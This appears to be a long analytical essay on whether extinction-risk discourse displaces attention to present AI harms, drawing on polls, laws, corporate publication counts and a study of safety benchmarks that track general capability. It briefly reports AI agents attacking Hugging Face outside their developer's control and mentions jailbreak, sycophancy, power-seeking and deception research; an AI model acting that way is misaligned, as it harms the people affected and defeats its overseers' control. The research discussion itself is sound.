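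In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) contrast this paper with the experiments. They treat distraction as contested and its effect on institutions as an open question. The paper and the experiments don't contradict each other, since people could keep worrying about bias while the bodies that represent them discuss something else.

### Indicators from 2023

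Swoboda and colleagues relied on a 2023 analysis by someone who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. The analyst looked for signs of distraction from present harms in five kinds of evidence, comparing the months before and after spring 2023, when existential risk became news, but described each kind of evidence as weak on its own.

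The first was policy. Besides President Biden's executive order, the analyst pointed to bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced between June and November 2023 on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes, election interference and liability for AI-generated content. The bills show that legislators still had present harms in mind, although introducing a bill takes little effort.

Second, the analyst looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards, using a simple statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, since a popular new chatbot might make people search for everything related to AI. Searches about existential risk had no clear relationship with searches for most of the 14 topics, organisations and people associated with present harms. More searches about existential risk went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased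 AI, and for the linguist Emily Bender. They also went with fewer searches for "AI ethics" (by 0.1 standard deviations) and for copyright (by 0.3).

The copyright result is interesting because copyright has probably cost the companies more in settlements than any other present harm. But total searches for copyright still rose after the spring, and the analyst admitted that the model surely left out other influences. A lawsuit in the news, for example, would increase searches for copyright without affecting searches about extinction.

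People who worked on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly after extinction became news as they had before. Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, who co-writes the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, saw sudden jumps around that time or soon after. This may be because reporters covering the warnings wanted somebody to dispute them. Critics who gain an audience this way may end up spending much of their time talking about extinction, the topic they say distracts from present harms.

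Funding for work on present harms held up too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. It gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for this work. But foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the spring.

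The last comparison was with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that concern about climate change distracts from habitat loss. The analyst decided that this proved little because hardly any environmentalists care only about local, immediate damage, so there is almost nobody to make the complaint.

Together, the indicators make a rapid collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely. But they cover only a few months, so a slow shift in what institutions pay attention to would hardly show up in them.

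### News coverage, hearings and official documents

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a longer and more recent period, using English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and sorted those effects into categories. An article could fall into several. Societal risks, such as job loss and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

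The language model made many mistakes sorting the effects, and most articles behind paywalls are missing, but the errors would have to be enormous to put extinction ahead of jobs. The same three researchers found similar priorities in a study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), with socioeconomic and environmental risks first.

Displacement looks most plausible for environmental harm. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets, and environmental risk in 0.7%, compared with 2.4%. But a simpler explanation is political: right-leaning outlets are often less interested in environmental damage of any kind.

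Leach (2026) argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that it was mostly optimism that pushed present harms aside in Congress. Leach analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that industry witnesses promoted three ideas that senators adopted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. None of the three is about extinction. When executives said AI might one day help to cure cancer, senators repeated the claim without the "might". Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns. The themes are one person's interpretation, and Leach was looking for beliefs about progress, so fear of catastrophe may have played a bigger part than the themes suggest.

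*Regulating AI* (2026) found that American states' policy documents on AI also discussed benefits for government services more often than harms, by 83% to 58%.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal documents on AI by the risks that appear in them. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include laws, proposed bills and executive orders. A risk counted as treated in detail when a document set out clear measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

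| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

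The federal government has neglected work and the environment, as critics say, but it has also neglected the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals. That scenario is central to most warnings about extinction, yet it appears in under 6% of the documents, so it seems unlikely to have crowded out much else. A critic could also count the documents on dangerous capabilities, since a model that can help to build weapons is part of the catastrophic case. Catastrophe would then get more attention than discrimination, though still less than fraud. The counts combine six years, so they don't show whether anything changed in 2023. They also leave out general laws on employment and discrimination, which apply whether or not an employer uses AI.

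### Laws and institutions in 2025 and 2026

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse images.

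A public body therefore dropped one of the harms that critics care about most while keeping the most serious risks, which supports the distraction hypothesis. But crime is also a present harm, and the word the government removed from the body's name was "safety". The change came three days after Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. A wish to get along with Washington, where bias had become an unwelcome subject, explains the change at least as well as fear of extinction does.

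The record in Europe is more mixed. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. These duties, the part of the Act that deals most directly with biased decisions, had been due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models, including extra ones for models that pose "systemic" risks, took effect on schedule in August 2025. The distraction hypothesis would predict this delay to rules on discrimination but not to rules on catastrophic risk.

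But the same amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so European legislators were still addressing present harms whose victims are easy to picture. The European Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and the burden on business. Companies had also lobbied for the delay, which is a more direct explanation than talk of extinction.

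California's record does not easily fit the hypothesis that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and within weeks he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire people. Those two decisions could be read as support for the hypothesis, but in September 2026, when public attention to extinction was rising fast, California enacted laws on auditing AI and on firing by AI alone. Auditing can serve either concern, depending on what the auditors look for, but the law on firing is clearly about work.

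Some rules may help with both kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that regulating current harms could also make existential catastrophe less likely. Liability laws prompted by fear of rogue AI may likewise help with present harms. In the autumn of 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, and an observer quoted in the newsletter thezvi reported that every senator there seemed to want much tougher liability for developers. If Congress wrote such a law broadly, a person defrauded by a chatbot might also be able to sue under it. The report comes from a sympathetic observer who was plainly delighted with the hearing, and it doesn't record any votes.

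### Polls from the autumn of 2026

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025) argued that messages about existential risk had failed to mobilise the public for long. Less than a year later, public attention to AI jumped after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The pollster David Shor said, in a post that thezvi reproduced, that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. If worry about extinction crowds out other worries, the effect should have appeared during this period.

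In Shor's figures, 80% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI as a whole ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. With AI that low on the list, concern about extinction could grow by displacing concern about issues other than AI, so it need not reduce concern about jobs.

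The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans saw a "high" risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing and 54% of greater economic inequality, compared with 33% for human extinction. This 33% is probably lower than Shor's 64% because of the wording, since a person can think it likely that AI "could" pose a threat without calling the risk high.

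In the same poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40% to 24%) and greater inequality (66% to 36%). If worry about extinction crowded out other worries, we would expect the party more worried about extinction to be less worried about inequality. The pattern doesn't show that one worry causes the other, because Democrats may simply be more suspicious of AI companies or of anything the Trump administration supports.

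People gave both concerns about equal weight when asked what the government should do. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half want it to prioritise promoting innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A truck driver they interviewed was worried about self-driving trucks, including one that might replace his own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, also found that Americans were concerned about jobs and wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

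These polls rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which the public forgets about jobs once it hears about extinction. Concern could still have declined slightly, because it was high in October but might have been even higher in August.

### Why the record can't settle causation

Many events raise concern about both present harms and extinction. The attack on Hugging Face was a crime against a company and a case of AI systems acting outside their developer's control. Concern about jobs could rise after such an event, but by less than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction.

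Laws can also lag behind legislators' concerns. A bill can take years to pass, so a statute from September 2026 may reflect what legislators cared about in 2024, and the effects of a distraction in 2026 might not show until 2028. Diplomacy, unfinished standards, lobbying and ordinary bargaining also influenced the outcomes in Britain, Europe and California, and three cases are far too few to separate their effects.

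Researchers could do better by following individual committees in state legislatures. When a committee takes up a bill on catastrophic risk, they could count how many bills on bias, employment or privacy it hears that session, and compare the number with earlier sessions and with similar committees that had no catastrophic-risk bill. This comparison would still be flawed, because a chair who welcomes a bill on catastrophic risk may welcome every bill on AI.

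## What company laboratories publish and what they leave unstudied

Companies' influence on research is easier to measure than their influence on public attention, because papers have dates, subjects and authors with known employers. Critics expect company researchers to prefer pre-deployment research, which studies a model in the laboratory before release, for example by testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. They expect these researchers to avoid post-deployment research, which studies what the model does in real use, for example whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others.

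### Papers from five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research on generative AI published by five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected those from Anthropic's website. They also collected OpenAI's papers from its website.

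Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include bias, privacy and governance. They found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", and using a language model to reject false matches. A model also assigned each safety paper to exactly one of eight categories.

Computer science papers can have dozens of authors from many institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship. A paper with two authors from OpenAI and two from elsewhere counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety papers made up about 17% of the companies' total and 12% of the universities', so the complaint has to be about which parts of safety the companies study, not that they neglect safety as a whole.

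The topics that company laboratories choose matter because other researchers cite their work so often. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, and Google DeepMind had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. The real gap is wider because the data leave out an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback that had about 13,000 citations.

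The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output in both grew quickly. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to check the testing and evaluation papers and found that between 15% and 35% dealt substantively with real use after deployment. The share was about the same for companies and universities.

The difference was larger on ethics and bias, which was far more prominent in the universities' research. Strauss and colleagues write that this work "now only receives attention from academic researchers". "Only" is probably too strong, because their charts show no number for a category with fewer than ten papers, so a company with several papers on bias could appear to have none. The labels may also exaggerate the gap. Strauss and colleagues found that well-cited papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, were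 classified under alignment. A company paper on training a model not to stereotype people could easily have been classified there too.

That would fit another of their observations, that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality and try to fix it before release. University researchers more often look for statistical differences in how a system treats groups of people. A company can do a lot of work on bias before release without finding out whether a lender's customers get fair decisions.

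### High-risk subjects

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, not just those about safety, for keywords on eight high-risk subjects. They found matches in 217 university papers (6%) and 67 company papers (4%). The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many papers the companies would have published if they had covered each subject at the universities' rate.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
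|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Behavioural effects (sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness) | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A gap of less than two percentage points is weak evidence that companies avoid subjects that independent researchers pursue. Universities also published very little on most of these subjects, and the companies were only about one paper short on behavioural effects. The real shortfalls are in misinformation, medicine and finance.

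The companies published twice as much on accuracy as they would have at the universities' rate. This makes commercial sense, since a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product. If accuracy is excluded, the shares fall to about 5.4% for universities and 3.0% for companies, so including it partly obscures how little the companies published on subjects with less commercial value.

The keywords are crude, however. Only 26% of the papers that matched on medicine and 18% of those on finance were about safety, so a paper about predicting share prices could count as research on a high-risk subject. The search probably missed relevant papers too. The keywords for behavioural effects include "addictive" but nothing about companionship, so the fact that Strauss and colleagues found no papers on people forming relationships with chatbots is weaker evidence of a gap. None of the eight subjects covers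 job loss or energy use, which critics often mention.

The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. It gives 57 university papers on medicine where the table has 53, and its totals of 217 and 67 are slightly below the column sums of 220 and 70, perhaps because some papers matched two subjects. It gives the usual ratio of university to company papers as 2.5 to 1, but that is the ratio without safety papers, and the correct figure is 2.3. The largest error works against the paper's argument. In the text, the ratio widens to "3 or 5 times" for misinformation and medicine, but in the table it is 6.6 and 5.9.

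Strauss and colleagues have interests of their own. All four belong to the AI Disclosures Project, and their paper recommends that companies disclose more data, in line with the project's name. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the work. These interests are a reason to look at other people's counts too, though they don't make the paper's counts wrong.

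### Earlier and later counts

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how much AI firms publish on responsible AI, which covers AI's ethical, social and legal aspects. Most firms showed limited or no engagement, and even the leading ones published significantly less on the subject than leading universities did. Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap in research on ethics and bias.

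*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It deliberately leaves out research on systems already in use, so its count can't show whether the companies neglect present-day harms. The count is more useful for seeing which kinds of pre-deployment research the companies prefer.

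| Type of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Small models built to misbehave, for study | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
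| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 |

In the most common type of safety research, people or another model rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This reduces offensive answers and also makes the model more helpful, which customers pay for. Delaney and colleagues considered usefulness, reputation and regulation as the main incentives behind companies' choices, and usefulness explains this type best.

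These numbers fit poorly with the theory that companies fund safety research to keep people thinking about extinction. A company with that aim would presumably publish many papers about models that seek power or deceive their developers, but there were very few. More than a third of all the papers dealt with a technique that improves the product.

Silva more recently counted conference papers by all authors, not just companies, and found a similar pattern up to 2025. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception or the control of misaligned models. This must undercount the existing work, since companies often publish such results in blog posts or in the reports that accompany new models. But if researchers have left peer-reviewed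 work on bias for safety, most have moved to the study and training of language models rather than the study of catastrophes.

Silva also found that only 0.8% of safety papers drew on deployed systems, against 4.8% of ethics papers. Both shares are low, but the difference holds across the whole field and supports Strauss and colleagues' view that safety research stays close to the laboratory. Meanwhile, ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept a steady share of 5% to 7% of accepted papers.

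### Closed usage data

Universities may publish little on post-deployment harms because they can't see them. The companies hold the records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong. Outsiders rely on incidents reported in the press, public tests and the few released collections of chat logs. This complicates the comparison between 4% and 6%, because lack of access to data could lower the universities' figure too. If so, the companies' unwillingness to share data would make them look better in the comparison than they deserve.

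Companies publish some usage data. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not businesses that reached the model through its API, the interface for building it into other products. Those products may lack the app's safeguards. A bank or an employer would normally use the API, so some of the decisions that critics worry about most were the least visible.

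Researchers often have to ask employees how their companies handle responsible AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers on these practices. Academics took part in 87% of the papers and people from industry in about 20%. Most relied on interviews or workshops, and few used observation or experiments. Researchers can learn from interviews why a team dropped a bias test, but interviews aren't a good way to find out how many customers the bias affected.

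Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share their data in tiers, at least for high-risk uses. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The companies would supply privacy-protected logs of how people use the system, traces of how it produced its outputs, and records of which model version was running. A researcher who found a pattern of unfair loan decisions could then link it to a particular model.

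Privacy is a serious objection to sharing chatbot data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing a name from a conversation may not hide who wrote it. Companies also have reason to fear that plaintiffs' lawyers would use the data against them. Strauss and colleagues therefore want a "safe harbour", a legal protection for companies that share data. American banks already have a similar protection. They must report suspicious transactions to the government, and customers can't successfully sue them for reports made in good faith. But a broad safe harbour for AI companies could also deprive injured people of evidence they need in court.

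### Publication review

Even when company researchers have the data and want to publish, they usually need permission. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". Google had by then forced out Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and it later dismissed another, Margaret Mitchell. According to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, executives told staff in 2021 that they were working to regain trust, promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

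In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look bad beside its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

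Competition explains much of this. The rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A current researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) couldn't imagine the laboratory publishing "the transformer papers" now. Those papers, from 2017 onwards, described the design that nearly all of today's language models use, including those of Google's competitors. A company that regrets giving away such an idea has reason to become more secretive even if it isn't concerned about its image. Competition is a weaker explanation for the reported reluctance to make Gemini look bad, because a paper about a model's failures may give rivals little to copy.

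Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, but incomplete records in the database they used may account for part of it. In their data, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably fewer. Over the same period, the number of papers accepted at ten AI conferences rose by 35% in Silva's count, and several universities are unlikely to have lost interest in language models during such a boom.

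Companies can also publish safety results late. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

The dispute at OpenAI was about research on job loss from AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays WIRED's claim that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as figures on the jobs AI might replace.

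OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged staff to act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes", according to a summary of WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. This could be a request for solutions as well as problems, but it could also make a researcher hesitate to submit a paper that contains only a problem.

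OpenAI's economists went on publishing, and in April 2026 they released a study that put 18% of American jobs at "relatively higher risk" in the near term. Morningstar presented the study as pushing back against gloomier forecasts, since the economists considered reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses even in those jobs. A company that wanted to hide the subject altogether would not publish a figure that high. But the study can't settle the argument about censorship, since a company that disclosed its findings selectively would also publish the reassuring ones.

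The accounts from both companies depend on a handful of researchers, most of them anonymous and some with grievances. They are still better evidence than a count of papers, because they describe findings that met resistance. Readers can't tell from a count whether a missing study was blocked or whether nobody thought of doing it.

### Why the gaps exist

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, but their data don't test either. At least five explanations fit some of the evidence.

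As far as these counts show, company research isn't thinnest on the harms that cost companies the most. It should be if they choose subjects to deflect attention from costly remedies. Copyright has produced the largest settlement, yet companies published almost nothing on it, about as much as universities with the same total output would have. The clearest gaps are on misinformation, where the victims bear most of the loss, and on bias, where liability often falls on the firms that use the model. A defender of the theory could reply that companies avoid research on bias to keep liability with those firms, which is possible but hard to test with two papers on copyright and eight on misinformation.

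Fear of liability is a related explanation, though a company could act on it without wanting to mislead the public. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company is more likely to be found negligent if it demonstrably knew about a danger that later causes harm. This applies to catastrophic risks too. They expected companies to avoid deliberately building small models that misbehave, partly because the results could be used against the companies, but noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the method. Liability doesn't explain the dispute at OpenAI very well, since a worker who loses a job to software generally has no legal claim against its developer. If the allegations are true, fear of bad publicity is the more likely reason.

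Companies may also leave some subjects to people who are better at them. Universities have teaching hospitals, law schools and social scientists, which could explain the gap on medicine. But if this were the reason, companies would study real use more, because only they have the data to do it properly, and Strauss and colleagues found the opposite. The explanation doesn't fit interpretability either. Delaney and colleagues thought universities were well suited to that work because it doesn't require the largest models, yet almost a quarter of the companies' safety papers were about it.

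The beliefs of researchers probably matter as well. Reducing large-scale AI risks was an important founding aim of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who share that aim will tend to apply there. They may consider bias a real problem and still prefer to work on alignment. A comparison with Meta and Microsoft, which have different origins, would help, but the figures on high-risk subjects combine all five companies. Sincere belief also doesn't explain why so few of the papers were about power-seeking or deception, unless the researchers thought that work on human feedback was the best way to prevent both.

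Finally, companies may do the research and not publish it as papers. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, although some of these discuss persuasion. Companies also keep some research internal. Facebook's employees had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers for years before a former colleague, Frances Haugen, released their findings in 2021. If AI companies have similar unpublished findings, the complaint that they fail to study present-day harms is wrong, but they would be open to the more serious complaint that they know about the harms and don't disclose them.

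Companies' reports on misuse show how hard it is to separate these explanations. In 2025 Anthropic described customers who had used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. These are present-day harms, so the company was not avoiding the subject entirely, but in each case the culprit was a customer. Strauss and colleagues say that companies disclose much less about harms that follow from their own pursuit of profit, such as those caused by a chatbot designed to keep people talking. Deflection, fear of lawsuits, or a security team whose job is to catch criminals would each produce that pattern.

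| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Deflection | Whether reviewers block unwelcome findings that carry no legal risk and reveal no trade secrets |
| Liability | Whether companies publish more after a law protects them from suits over data they share |
| Comparative advantage | What university researchers study once they have the same usage data |
| Researchers' beliefs | Whether people keep their topics when they move between companies and universities |
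| Unpublished internal work | Lists of internal studies, and the staff time spent on each subject |

The records of publication review would be the most useful of these. For every paper that employees submitted, an auditor could note the subject, whether the findings made the company look bad, exposed it to lawsuits or helped competitors, and what the reviewers decided. If the company delayed papers on new training methods but released unflattering findings about its products, commercial secrecy would explain the restrictions. If it released flattering findings but held back unflattering ones that no rival or plaintiff could use, critics would have much better evidence than a count of published papers. The auditor would also need to interview the researchers, since people who have seen a few papers blocked may stop submitting similar work.

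## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability

More than a third of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about human feedback, which also improves the product. Companies usually cite benchmarks, standard tests that score each model, as evidence that such work makes models safer. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can report ordinary product progress as progress in safety. This kind of safetywashing would overstate safety work rather than hide present-day harms.

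Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely track general ability. Nine of the twelve researchers belonged to the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so this criticism comes mostly from people who want more safety research.

### The method

The first step is to run a set of models through the same ability tests and record the scores in a matrix B, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j. For their main results, Ren and colleagues used 26 open chat models and 12 tests of things like school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense.

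The tests have different scales, so the next step is to standardise each column:

zᵢⱼ = (Bᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here μⱼ is the models' average score on test j, and σⱼ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much their scores vary. A z of 1 means a model scored one standard deviation above average.

The third step combines the n tests into one capability score, c, for each model:

cᵢ = zᵢ₁v₁ + zᵢ₂v₂ + … + zᵢₙvₙ

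The weights v₁ to vₙ are the first principal component, meaning that of all weights whose squares add up to one, they make the capability scores vary most between models. When models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the capability score is a reasonable summary of general ability. It captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores.

Finally, the researchers rank the m models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer, and calculate Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, it is:

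ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. The coefficient ρ is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The following illustration uses five invented models, two ability tests and two safety benchmarks.

| Invented model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak test |
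|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.93 | 30 | 62 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −0.73 | 45 | 48 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.47 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 1.20 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 1.93 | 70 | 51 |

With only two ability tests whose scores rise together, both weights are 1/√2, about 0.707. Model A's standardised scores are −1.41 and −1.32, so its capability score is (−1.41 − 1.32) × 0.707 = −1.93.

The truthfulness quiz ranks the models in the same order as capability does, except that B and C are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For the jailbreak test, which measures how often a model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers, the squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

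Suppose a company replaces model C with model E. It can announce that truthfulness rose from 40 to 70, even if all it did was train a bigger model. The jailbreak score fell from 55 to 51, and the company would have had to do something besides making the model more capable to raise it.

### Results by area

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

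| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Oversight of systems more able than people | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
| | Resistance to sycophancy | −0.67 |
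| Bias | BBQ, questions with enough information | 0.77 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, questions without enough information | −0.37 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| | Root mean squared calibration error | 0.20 |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI (misleading text) | 0.82 |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Misuse | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |
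| | Lack of knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

Correlations with the computing used in training were similar in most areas. The correlation was 0.92 for QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A developer could therefore raise many of these scores just by spending more on training.

The two calibration results come from the same models and questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Imagine two perfectly calibrated models, one always 70% confident and the other always 90% confident. Their calibration error is zero, but the Brier score adds a term equal to the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. That is 0.21 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, and a lower Brier score is better. The second model gets credit for better calibration when it is only more accurate. (For calibration, the correlations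 in the table are with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capability score.)

Ren and colleagues had helped create several of the benchmarks they studied, including the weapons and jailbreak tests that came out well. But some of them had created ETHICS, which came out badly, so they don't seem to have chosen a method that favoured their own work.

### Alignment work and better products

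The alignment benchmarks give higher scores to answers people prefer, and people prefer competent answers. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. In MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations using criteria meant to match human preferences. Some of the best base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models.

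One argument against this kind of research is that it is only "business alignment", which fits models to customers' preferences about code, summaries and copy-editing. Ren and colleagues list this among the arguments they consider unreliable without measurements, but their own measurements support it.

The same overlap affects research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was intended for such experiments but has since become an ordinary measure of ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure models' knowledge and separate that from their safety.

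Work that improves the product can still be real safety work, because a model that misunderstands instructions is more dangerous as well as less useful. But a company deserves less credit for safety research it would have paid for anyway, and philanthropists have less reason to fund it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a short summary of the benchmark study by the same researchers, recommends working on safety problems that making models larger won't solve.

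Some parts of alignment also correlate less with general ability. The correlation was 0.58 for a test of following simple instructions, such as writing a set number of words, but only 0.16 for a test in which someone tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. A company that wanted to show progress in alignment could report results from the second, harder test.

### Present-day harms and long-term risk

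If companies used long-term safety as cover for product work, we would expect scores on benchmarks for long-term risk to correlate with general ability, and scores on benchmarks for present-day harms not to. Part of the table fits this pattern, since the oversight benchmarks have some of the highest correlations and three of the four bias correlations are low.

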